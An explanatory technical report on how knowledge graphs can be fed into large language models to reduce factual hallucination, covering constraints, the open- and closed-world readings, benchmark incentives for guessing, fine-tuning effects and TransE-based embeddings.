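# Injecting Knowledge-Graph Constraints into Large Language Models to Reduce Factual Hallucination

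## What are knowledge-graph constraints, and where can they enter a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns which words tend to follow which from a very large body of writing, and can then answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, whether or not the answers are true. A knowledge graph stores facts in a much more rigid form, as relations between named things, often with logical rules attached. Researchers have tried many ways of feeding the graph into the model, hoping to make it state fewer falsehoods. Much of this work concerns specialised fields such as medicine, finance and the life sciences, where a confident wrong answer can cause serious harm.

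In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) deliberately define a knowledge graph broadly, as a graph that conveys knowledge of the real world, with entities as its nodes and relations as its edges. They trace the term "knowledge graph" back to at least 1972 and its modern use to Google's announcement of the Google Knowledge Graph in 2012. Volunteers build some of these graphs in public, such as Wikidata, while companies and central banks keep others private.

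### Triples and false statements

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, in that order. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses Marie Curie as an example. The triple (Marie Curie, wonAward, Nobel Prize in Physics) records an award she won, and (Marie Curie, type, Physicist) places her in a class.

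A factual hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false about the world. "Hallucination" can also mean a statement that departs from a source the model was given, and a statement can be one kind without being the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. That agrees with the training data but is false by the end of 2024. In another example, a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document.

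Bang and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for departures from the training data or the input, and call the Tokyo problem one of factuality. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses the word for both, distinguishing factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but Bang and colleagues also point out that judging factuality requires a standard outside the model, which a knowledge graph can provide. An answer that agrees with the graph can still be false if the graph is wrong.

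### From facts to constraints

A triple can express a single fact, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile". To express a general statement, such as "all capitals are cities", a graph needs an ontology, which formally describes the kinds of things in the graph and the relations they may have, or a set of logical rules of the form "if this holds, then that holds". A constraint is a condition that facts or answers must satisfy, such as "only a person has a birth date".

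Hogan and colleagues illustrate the common kinds of constraint with an imaginary graph for a Chilean tourist board. A domain constraint sets the class of a relation's head, so anything that has a venue must be an event. A range constraint sets the class of the tail, so anything that is an event's venue must belong to the class of venues. Disjoint classes share no members. For example, nothing in the tourist graph is both a city and a region. A functional relation, such as a place's population, allows only one value per entity. Subclass rules make every member of a class a member of its parent class, so every city is also a place. If-then rules can join several triples. For example, if a festival's location is a hall and that hall is part of a park, then the festival's location is also the park.

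In OWL, the Web Ontology Language and the most widely adopted language for ontologies, reasoning programs mostly use these conditions to infer new facts rather than to flag errors. If someone enters a triple that gives a song a venue, a program that applies the domain constraint will infer that the song is an event. It will find a contradiction only if the ontology also declares songs and events disjoint. Similarly, if a person has two birthplaces under two names, the program will infer that both names refer to one place unless the graph contains a statement that they differ, because OWL does not assume that different names refer to different things. An ontology with many domain and range statements can therefore still catch very few errors if its builders left out the statements about what is disjoint or different.

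### What a missing fact means

No large knowledge graph is complete, so anyone who uses one has to decide whether to treat a missing triple as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption).

In the example graph of Razniewski and colleagues, Curie's only citizenship is Polish. Under the closed-world reading, the answer to whether she was an Australian citizen is "no", while under the open-world reading it is "unknown". Here "no" is correct. But Curie also held Russian and French citizenship, which the graph lacks, so the closed-world answer for France is wrongly "no". The open-world reading avoids that mistake, but under it a graph containing only positive facts can never justify answering "no" to any question.

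The choice matters when a program uses the graph to judge a model's answers. A closed-world check raises a false alarm on "Curie was a French citizen", meaning that it flags a correct answer as wrong. An open-world check does not reject the false answer "Curie was an Australian citizen". Razniewski and colleagues consider the closed-world reading reasonable in limited domains, such as a company's database of its own employees and orders, and the open-world reading more suitable for web-scale graphs. OWL takes the open-world reading. The local closed-world assumption is a compromise that treats only chosen parts of the graph as complete.

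### Who controls MyBank?

A case from a large European central bank brings facts, rules and names together. Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, ask who ultimately controls a bank they call MyBank. It has four direct shareholders:

| Shareholder | Share of MyBank |
|---|---|
| AlphaCorp | 40% |
| BetaCorp | 24.5% |
| Beta Corp Spa | 24.5% |
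| Alpha2Corp | 11% |

BetaCorp and Beta Corp Spa are different companies. BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp. AlphaCorp in turn controls Beta Corp Spa, and Alpha2Corp is its subsidiary.

Company A controls company B if A directly owns more than 50% of B, or if A controls a group of companies that together own more than 50% of B. This rule is recursive because it defines control in terms of control, so a program has to apply it repeatedly until it finds no new control relations. The ultimate controller is a controller that no other company controls.

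No shareholder has a direct majority of MyBank, so the second branch has to settle the matter. AlphaCorp holds 40% itself, and the two companies under it hold 24.5% and 11%:

40 + 24.5 + 11 = 75.5%

BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp and, through it, the other two companies. Together, these three hold 75.5% of MyBank, and BetaCorp's own stake brings the total to 100%. Without Alpha2Corp, BetaCorp would still control 89%, so the outcome would be the same. AlphaCorp and BetaCorp therefore both control MyBank, but BetaCorp is the ultimate controller because it controls AlphaCorp.

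Nishat and colleagues show two wrong answers to this question. A language model without access to the graph added AlphaCorp's 40% to Alpha2Corp's 11%, got 51% and named AlphaCorp. AlphaCorp does control MyBank under the rule, although the paper describes that conclusion as the error. The mistake was to stop at AlphaCorp, because the model lacked the fact that BetaCorp stands above it. The second model had been trained further on the ownership graph, but it confused the two similar names. It took BetaCorp for AlphaCorp's subsidiary, added 24.5, 40 and 11, and again named AlphaCorp, this time with 75.5%. That total is correct for AlphaCorp because the two similarly named companies hold equal stakes, so checking only the sum would not have revealed the mistake.

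A reader who knew all the facts and identified the companies correctly but didn't know the rule would probably also choose AlphaCorp, because it is the largest direct shareholder. Answering correctly requires all three, and AlphaCorp is the tempting answer when any one is missing.

The rule itself needs care. Bellomarini, Sallinger and Gottlob (2018), in *The Vadalog System*, write it for a reasoning program in two lines, which in slightly simplified notation are:

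```
Own(x, y, w), w > 0.5  →  Control(x, y)
Control(x, y), Own(y, z, w), v = sum of w over all such y, v > 0.5  →  Control(x, z)
```

The database stores only the ownership facts, and the program derives control from them. Read literally, the second line adds up the shares held by companies that x controls but omits any shares x holds itself. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) includes those shares by treating every company as controlling itself. In one of the paper's cases, a person owns 80% of company 1 and 30% of company 3, and company 1 owns another 31% of company 3. With the person's own shares, the total is 61%, so the person controls company 3. Under the 2018 lines, or the wording in Nishat and colleagues, only the 31% counts, so the person does not control it. BetaCorp passes the control test under either rule. But a program will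 apply a slightly wrong rule to every company in the graph, and the Italian company graph in the 2020 paper has nearly 7 million nodes and 6.25 million ownership links.

The four stakes in MyBank add up to 100%, so its list of direct shareholders must be complete and can safely be read as closed-world. But the claim that no company controls BetaCorp rests only on the absence of a triple. On an open-world reading, the graph establishes only that BetaCorp controls MyBank, and another company may control BetaCorp.

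### How a model picks the next word

Almost all current language models use the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token (a word or part of a word). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares a vector computed at the current position (the query) with vectors computed at each position (the keys), and uses the match to set how much of each position's content (its value vector) to mix in. A mask restricts this step to the current and earlier tokens (*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, 2026). The layers output a hidden vector for each position, which reflects the text up to that point.

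From the last hidden vector the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt after which "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one. The program picks a token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

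### Where the graph can enter

Each stage of this procedure offers an opening. For the MyBank question they look like this:

| Point of entry | What the graph supplies | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The sentence "BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp", ahead of the question | Likelier |
| Training data and loss | Questions and answers from the ownership graph, or a penalty for breaking the control rule | Likelier |
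| Input vectors | A vector for MyBank, learned from the graph, beside the vectors of the question | Likelier |
| Attention layers | A key vector and a value vector for each ownership triple | Likelier |
| Next-token choice | A list of permitted continuations | Guaranteed, for conditions a program can test on a partial answer |
| Finished answer | A control calculation to compare with the answer | Guaranteed, if the program reads the answer correctly and blocks every failure |

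The softmax explains most of the last column. The exponential of a number is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. Prompts, training, extra input vectors and extra attention entries shift the scores, which can make "BetaCorp" far more probable than "AlphaCorp" but can't bring the probability of "AlphaCorp" to zero. Always picking the most probable token doesn't solve this, because that token may still be wrong.

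The simplest way to add constraints is to write them into the prompt, but Nishat and colleagues warn that a model's existing biases can override them. Constraints can also be added through training. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) states that methods which put constraints into the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, "obviously cannot guarantee" that the model will satisfy them, though they can help a neural network learn from less data. The second wrong answer about MyBank came from a model with this sort of extra training on the graph's facts.

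Vectors can carry more structure than sentences can. Nishat and colleagues' system, ALIGNed-LLM, places an entity's graph-derived vector next to the vectors of the text. Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, discuss vectors that encode a rule as geometry. For example, if every employee is a person, the region for "employee" lies inside the region for "person". They concede that it is unclear how to extend this to language models. Even if the geometry were exact, it would constrain only the vectors, not the words the model generates. Attention entries have the same limit. *KBLaM* (2024) presents a system that turns each triple into a knowledge token, made up of a key vector and a value vector, and injects these tokens into every attention layer. The model can then attend to a triple as it attends to a word in the question, but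 it can also give the triple very little weight.

In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of every token that would break a constraint to zero, and the model chooses among the rest. This guarantees that the output meets the constraint, but the guarantee is narrow. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026), a paper on generative networks under logical constraints, similarly notes that each method for building constraints into the output covers a specific class of constraints. A list of registered company names would stop a model from making up a company as a shareholder of MyBank, but it would not stop the model from naming "AlphaCorp", which is on the list. To exclude "AlphaCorp", a program would first have to work out who controls MyBank, which already answers the question. Mousavi and Termehchy add that constrained decoding often makes the text less coherent and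 has trouble with indirect errors, where something false the model has learned about one entity distorts its answer about another.

Finally, a system can apply constraints after the model has written its answer. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of how graphs can help language models, describes systems that extract the factual claims from an answer, check them against a trusted graph and prompt the model to revise any that fail. If a program withholds every failing answer, no answer that breaks the tested rules can reach the user. But a revised answer is new model output and needs its own check. The extraction step also has to distinguish BetaCorp from Beta Corp Spa, which the trained model failed to do. The rules themselves may also be wrong, since some published ontologies contradict the data they describe.

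## Why do language models get specialised facts wrong, and why does more training not settle it?

One of the wrong answers about MyBank came from a model without access to the ownership graph. It lacked the fact that BetaCorp stands above AlphaCorp, but it answered anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation for both the missing fact and the confident answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

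### Why true training text still leads to false answers

A base model is a language model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some of its errors come from errors in that text, but Kalai and colleagues show that we should expect a base model to produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test. A program looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and calls the statement valid if that probability is above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements, then

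model's error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/F − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the share of the model's own statements that pass the threshold and the share of training statements that do.

The inequality comes from the two ways the program can fail the test. Suppose it accepts 10% of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1/F, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes. Suppose instead that the program rejects 10% of the true statements. If the model is well calibrated, about 10% of its output also falls below the threshold. Hardly any of that output can be true, because there are only V true statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/F. Each kind of failure counts for only half the test, which gives the factor of 2.

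A base model writes few falsehoods only where truth and falsehood are easy to tell apart. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns they can learn. Birthdays have no such pattern, so nothing else about a person makes 4 March a better guess than 5 March.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. They assume that the right answer to each question is random and independent of all the other answers. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

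error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, W is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and s is the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers.

The paper's own illustration is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms show when that round figure holds. Suppose there are 100 million birthday examples and 20% of them are singletons. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/W is 0.0055, and the term with N comes to 0.0146. This leaves

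0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With one million examples the bound falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand it falls below zero and no longer limits the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning procedure whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, s, so for a large corpus s is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

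The errors in this result come from facts the model has never seen, not from facts it saw once and forgot. The singleton rate matters because, by an estimator due to Alan Turing, the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If many people are mentioned only once in the text, there are probably many more who are never mentioned. The model has learned that questions about birthdays usually get a date as an answer, so it gives a date for those people too.

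The bound assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that people ask about each subject as often as the text covers it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The bound depends more on the assumption that δ is small. They argue that if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its training loss, so ordinary training should remove most of the gap. Later training can undo this calibration, so the bound covers only base models. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it could answer very little. Such a system is similar to a knowledge graph with a query program.

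Specialised fields probably have a high share of such facts. For example, AlphaCorp's 40% stake in MyBank and Alpha2Corp's 11% stake can't be worked out from anything else about the companies, and a stake like this may appear in only one filing or in no public text at all. Models often lack even facts from a public graph. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2-S on questions made from Wikidata triples. For 36% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts with varied prompts, and it reliably gave the right answer to only 24%. Some specialised facts can be worked out from others, though, since the stakes in a company, for example, have to add up to 100%. The singleton bound doesn't apply to those facts.

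### Why models guess

After the first stage, developers train the model further to make it helpful and truthful, and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but might still rate an admission of ignorance below an answer containing false statements.

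They propose to tell the model the cost of a mistake. A question would come with a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and at 0.9 it costs nine. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as two points, but the formula makes it three.) Kalai and colleagues want these thresholds in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

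It is a convincing argument about incentives. It does not establish how much of any particular model's guessing comes from them.

### How often current models guess

The *AA-Omniscience* benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, penalises wrong answers. The firm had a language model write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics. The topics cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer does not lower it.

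The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand. It is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were false. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can reach a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question.

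In October 2026 the firm released a harder version without the questions that most models had come to answer correctly. The results around the start of November on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of all. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures for Carbon and Fable 5.1 imply the rest (marked "about"):

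| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but made more than four times as many false statements. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, even lower than Carbon's. So developers can separately change how much a model has learned and how readily it guesses. The hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

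Progress has been fast. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current questions are harder, so the gap between 13 and 54 understates the gain. Early on, models from three laboratories led the six fields, so the best model overall was not the best in every field. Artificial Analysis publishes each field's results relative to the other models in that field, so they can't be used to compare, say, law with health.

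Better abstention reduces false statements, but it leaves the questions unanswered. Even the most accurate model gave no correct answer to about a third of them. Someone who needs to know who controls MyBank gains only a little when a model abstains instead of answering wrongly.

### Training the facts in

The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Anyone with an ownership graph can turn each triple into a question-and-answer pair and train the model on those pairs.

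Gekhman and colleagues tested what this does to the facts a model already has. They sorted their Wikidata questions into those PaLM 2-S could sometimes answer (known) and those it never could (unknown), and then fine-tuned it on sets of equal size with different mixtures of the two. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When its score on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did little harm. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A straight line fitted the results well:

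accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

The damage was greatest in a model trained on unknown facts alone. On questions that PaLM 2-S had originally answered reliably, this model was right 95.6% of the time if training stopped early, but only 55.8% once it had learned every new fact. Gekhman and colleagues suggested stopping early or leaving out the unknown examples. Both protect the old facts, but neither helps teach the model the new ones.

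It is hard to be sure what a model was first trained on, so Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented people in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They created 3,000, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the details of 2,000 of them, and kept 1,000 of those 2,000 for testing. Then they fine-tuned the model on questions about people it had already been trained on, and compared the result with versions fine-tuned on sets in which every question of one kind was about people new to the model.

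Training on birth-year questions about unfamiliar people lowered accuracy on the test people's birth years, which the model had already learned, from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on other kinds of fact fell similarly when the training questions covered those facts for unfamiliar people. For universities, it fell from 44.2% to 17.9%. Training on new birth years had a smaller effect on other questions, lowering accuracy on death years from 65.0% to 61.8% and on real-world Wikidata questions from 19.9% to 17.9%.

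Dang and colleagues also found that the amount of new material mattered less than whether any kind of fact was entirely new. If some familiar birth years stayed in the training data, accuracy fell slowly at first as they added unfamiliar ones. Without the familiar ones, even a few new facts did severe damage. This is a bad sign for private graphs, which may contain whole relations the model has never seen.

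As the model's accuracy fell, it paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. The harm spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy dropped by 16.6% on questions that resembled the training questions in wording but not in meaning, and by only 6.7% on those with the same meaning in different words. Ending training with known facts undid much of the damage. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. Most of this work used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but checks on models of up to 32 billion parameters supported the main findings.

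### Similar names and a partial cure

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause and tested two remedies. They fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 facts the model reliably knew and 8,000 it did not know, then measured its accuracy on other facts that it had known beforehand. For Qwen 2.5-1.5B:

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
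|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Ordinary, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | about 91% |

In the third row, they froze the rest of the network and changed only the attention layers. The model learned the format of the questions but almost none of the new facts. This is useful for teaching a style of answer, but not for adding a graph. Self-distillation is more promising. A frozen copy of the model from an early point in the training acts as a reference, and the training loss gets a second term:

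loss = ordinary loss + λ × (distance between the model's next-word probabilities and the copy's)

The model can still learn new answers, but it is penalised for changing its other predictions. Scores on old facts fell about 2 points from their peak, instead of 15. On 15,000 ordinary instructions with facts mixed in, the drop was 1.7 points instead of 7.4.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model to place invented towns in real countries. Some towns had names pieced together from real ones, like "Bergadena", while others had random codes, like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million new facts, its accuracy on facts it had known fell by 39 points for the name-like towns and by at most 4 for the codes. The form of the name should have made little difference if the problem were a shortage of storage, or if training simply taught the model to answer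 whether or not it knew.

They explain the result with a simplified picture of memory in which the model stores each fact under a vector for its subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for every other place towards Greece, in proportion to how much that place's vector overlaps with Bergadena's. Milan's vector overlaps a lot, so the model may start to place Milan in Greece. A random code's vector overlaps much less with those of real cities. Names with some parts replaced by code fragments fell in between, both in this overlap and in the damage they did.

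This explanation differs slightly from that of Dang and colleagues, who varied the wording of the question, whereas Kaplan and colleagues varied the name inside it. Both explanations could be right, since both studies found that new facts do the most harm to whatever resembles them. That is a problem for specialised fields, where many names look alike. In the second wrong answer about MyBank, a model trained on the ownership graph confused BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa. The model mixed up two companies in the same graph rather than losing an older fact, but overlapping vectors could plausibly cause both kinds of error.

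Self-distillation weakens the case against adding facts through training, at least for models of this size, because most of the damage that seemed inevitable in earlier work now looks avoidable. But Kaplan and colleagues measured whether the model could repeat the facts it had trained on, which is easier than combining them to find an ultimate controller. Each change to the graph also requires more training, which looking facts up at answer time avoids.

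### Is missing knowledge really the problem?

Some errors clearly have a cause other than the lack of facts assumed so far. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three, even though the question contained all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

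Medicine offers the best evidence on how common such errors are. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, gave seven sets of medical tasks to seven general-purpose models and four that had received extra medical training. At the median, 76.6% of the general models' responses were free of hallucination, against 51.3% for the medical models (95% confidence interval for the difference, 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points). Google's general model Gemini-2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Such prompts significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge.

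Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge, not narrow specialisation. Their comparison of general and medical models supports this only weakly, because the models differed in more than their medical training. Gemini-2.5 Pro is a leading commercial system, while the medical group included the much smaller MedGemma. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper that presents MedGemma, makes a fairer comparison between two models of the same size. Physicians found inaccuracies in slightly fewer answers from the medical version (15.4%) than from the general model, Gemma 3 4B (18.5%). However, *MedVH*, a test of models that read medical images, found more hallucination in the medical models than in the general ones, even though the medical models did better on standard medical tasks.

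The finding about reasoning is more relevant to knowledge graphs, but it also needs careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if it is false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence, in ways that could alter a clinical decision. Their definition therefore includes errors of reasoning as well as false statements about the world. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* also warns that the figure comes from one study and one dataset.

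The mix of errors differs in other tests. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* sorted 11,909 errors by Chinese medical models. The largest group, 39.7%, was answers that left out important points. Broken causal reasoning made up 17.1% and invented content 16.1%. But on medical writing tasks, invented content made up 64% of the errors. The share of errors that better facts could prevent therefore depends heavily on the task.

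If the physicians' split is right, supplying facts alone could remove at most 28–36% of the hallucinations they examined. For a model that already gets 97% of such tasks right, that would raise accuracy by about one percentage point. The potential gain is much larger for questions that depend on recall, since even the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience misses about a third of them. It is larger still for private facts that no public text contains. Even with the facts, a model would still have to apply the control rule to answer the MyBank question.

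## How are knowledge-graph embeddings fed into a language model?

Training facts into a model seems to go wrong partly because similar names have overlapping vectors. A knowledge-graph embedding can avoid this by assigning each entity and relation a vector based on the surrounding triples rather than the spelling of its name, so BetaCorp and Beta Corp Spa get separate vectors. Training adjusts these vectors until true triples score higher than false ones. A language model needs some extra training before it can use the vectors, because its original training did not include them.

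### Facts as steps between points

The best-known simple embedding is TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013. It treats a relation as a step from one point to another. Adding the relation's vector r to the head's vector h should lead close to the tail's vector t:

h + r ≈ t

The distance between h + r and t measures how badly a triple fits. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the head is at (1, 2) and the relation is (3, −1). Then h + r is (4, 1). A true tail at (4, 1) has a distance of 0. A false tail at (1, 3) is off by 3 in one direction and 2 in the other, so its distance is

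√(3² + 2²) = √13 ≈ 3.6

The vectors start out random, and training moves them. If it only pulled true triples together, it could put every entity at the same point and set every relation to zero, and then false triples would fit perfectly too. So for each true triple the program also makes a corrupted one, by swapping the head or the tail for a random entity, and computes

loss = max(0, m + distance of true triple − distance of corrupted triple)

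The margin m is the minimum amount by which a corrupted triple's distance should exceed the true triple's. With a margin of 1, the example gives 1 + 0 − 3.6 = −2.6, so the loss is zero and the embeddings do not change. A corrupted tail at (4, 1.5) would have a distance of only 0.5, so the loss would be 0.5 and training would push that tail farther away.

Some of these random replacements will produce true statements. If a graph lacks Marie Curie's French citizenship, the program may pick France as a corrupted tail and push its vector away from hers. So TransE's training partly follows the closed-world reading, in which missing facts count as false.

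### What TransE cannot represent

Some ordinary relations don't fit this geometry. YAGO, a public graph built from Wikipedia and the dictionary WordNet, has a relation for marriage, which is symmetric. If Ann is married to Bob, a perfect fit requires

Ann + r = Bob and Bob + r = Ann

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 2r = 0, so the relation vector r must be zero, and Ann and Bob must have the same vector. Company control has a similar problem, although it isn't symmetric. If A controls B, B controls C and A therefore also controls C, then B and C must both equal A + r. Since C must also equal B + r, r is again zero.

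One-to-many relations push all the tails together. A parent with two children has only one point h + r, so both children would have to lie there. If they are at (4, 1) and (4, 3) instead, the best position for h + r is (4, 2), which is 1 away from each child, and an unrelated person at (4, 2) scores better than either. Many-to-one relations pull the heads together. All the shareholders of MyBank move towards one point, including BetaCorp and Beta Corp Spa, and only their other triples keep those two apart.

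RotatE, from 2019, represents entities with complex numbers, which can be treated as points on a plane, and a relation rotates each point by a fixed angle. A half turn represents marriage well, because two half turns lead back to the starting point and the spouses can still have different vectors. But a rotation takes each head entity to exactly one point, so one-to-many relations remain a problem. TransH, an earlier variant of TransE, eases this problem by first projecting entities onto a plane specific to the relation, where two children of the same parent can share a point even if their original vectors differ. Other embeddings use boxes instead of points, mainly to encode rules.

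### From retraining the model to adding one vector

The first systems to combine such vectors with language models trained the whole model. ERNIE (2019) uses a tool to find the entities a sentence mentions, then merges their TransE vectors with the word vectors in the middle of the network, as described by Fu, Zhang and colleagues in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023). In the first stage of training, the model learns to recover entities that have been hidden. KEPLER (2021) instead trains one network to guess hidden words and score triples at the same time, according to the summary in *Aligning Biomedical Texts and Knowledge Graphs* (2026). Both systems built on models like Google's BERT, which are tiny by today's standards. Retraining everything is much less practical with billions of parameters, so later systems freeze most of the language model and train a small connecting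 part.

ALIGNed-LLM, the system of Nishat and colleagues, has a very simple connecting part. They took the idea from LLaVA, which connects images to a language model in the same way. It answers a question as follows:

1. The program receives a question together with the entity it is about, for example "Who controls MyBank?" and MyBank.
2. It looks up that entity's TransE vector in a table. The vectors have 512 numbers for Wikidata and 1,024 for YAGO and the company graph, and they stay frozen.
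3. A projection layer turns the vector into one of the length that the language model uses for its tokens. The linear version multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant vector, H = WX + b. The "complex" version passes it through several such steps with a non-linear function after each.
4. The program joins the projected vector to the question's token vectors, and the model generates an answer from the combined sequence.

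For TinyLlama, whose token vectors have 2,048 numbers, the linear layer has about 2.1 million parameters, against 1.1 billion in the model.

Nishat and colleagues trained in two stages. They first froze the language model and trained only the projection, for 50 or 100 passes through the data depending on the graph. They then trained the projection and part of the language model together for a single pass, to avoid overfitting. The second stage used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

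They say that a change to the graph requires only new embeddings. This holds if the old vectors stay fixed. Running TransE again from a random start would move every entity's vector, and the projection would no longer fit.

### How large are the gains?

Nishat and colleagues compared each model with a version fine-tuned on the text of the same questions, without the vectors. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, without and with the vectors.

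| Test (number of questions) | Vicuna-13B | Mistral-7B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata (633) | 65.7 → 66.4 (+0.7) | 22.1 → 60.5 (+38.4) | 53.9 → 65.2 (+11.3) |
| YAGO (11,298) | 29.6 → 31.3 (+1.7) | 0.0 → 13.4 (+13.4) | 25.3 → 30.1 (+4.8) |
| Mintaka (3,702) | 57.6 → 63.0 (+5.4) | 55.2 → 56.8 (+1.6) | 38.9 → 40.2 (+1.3) |
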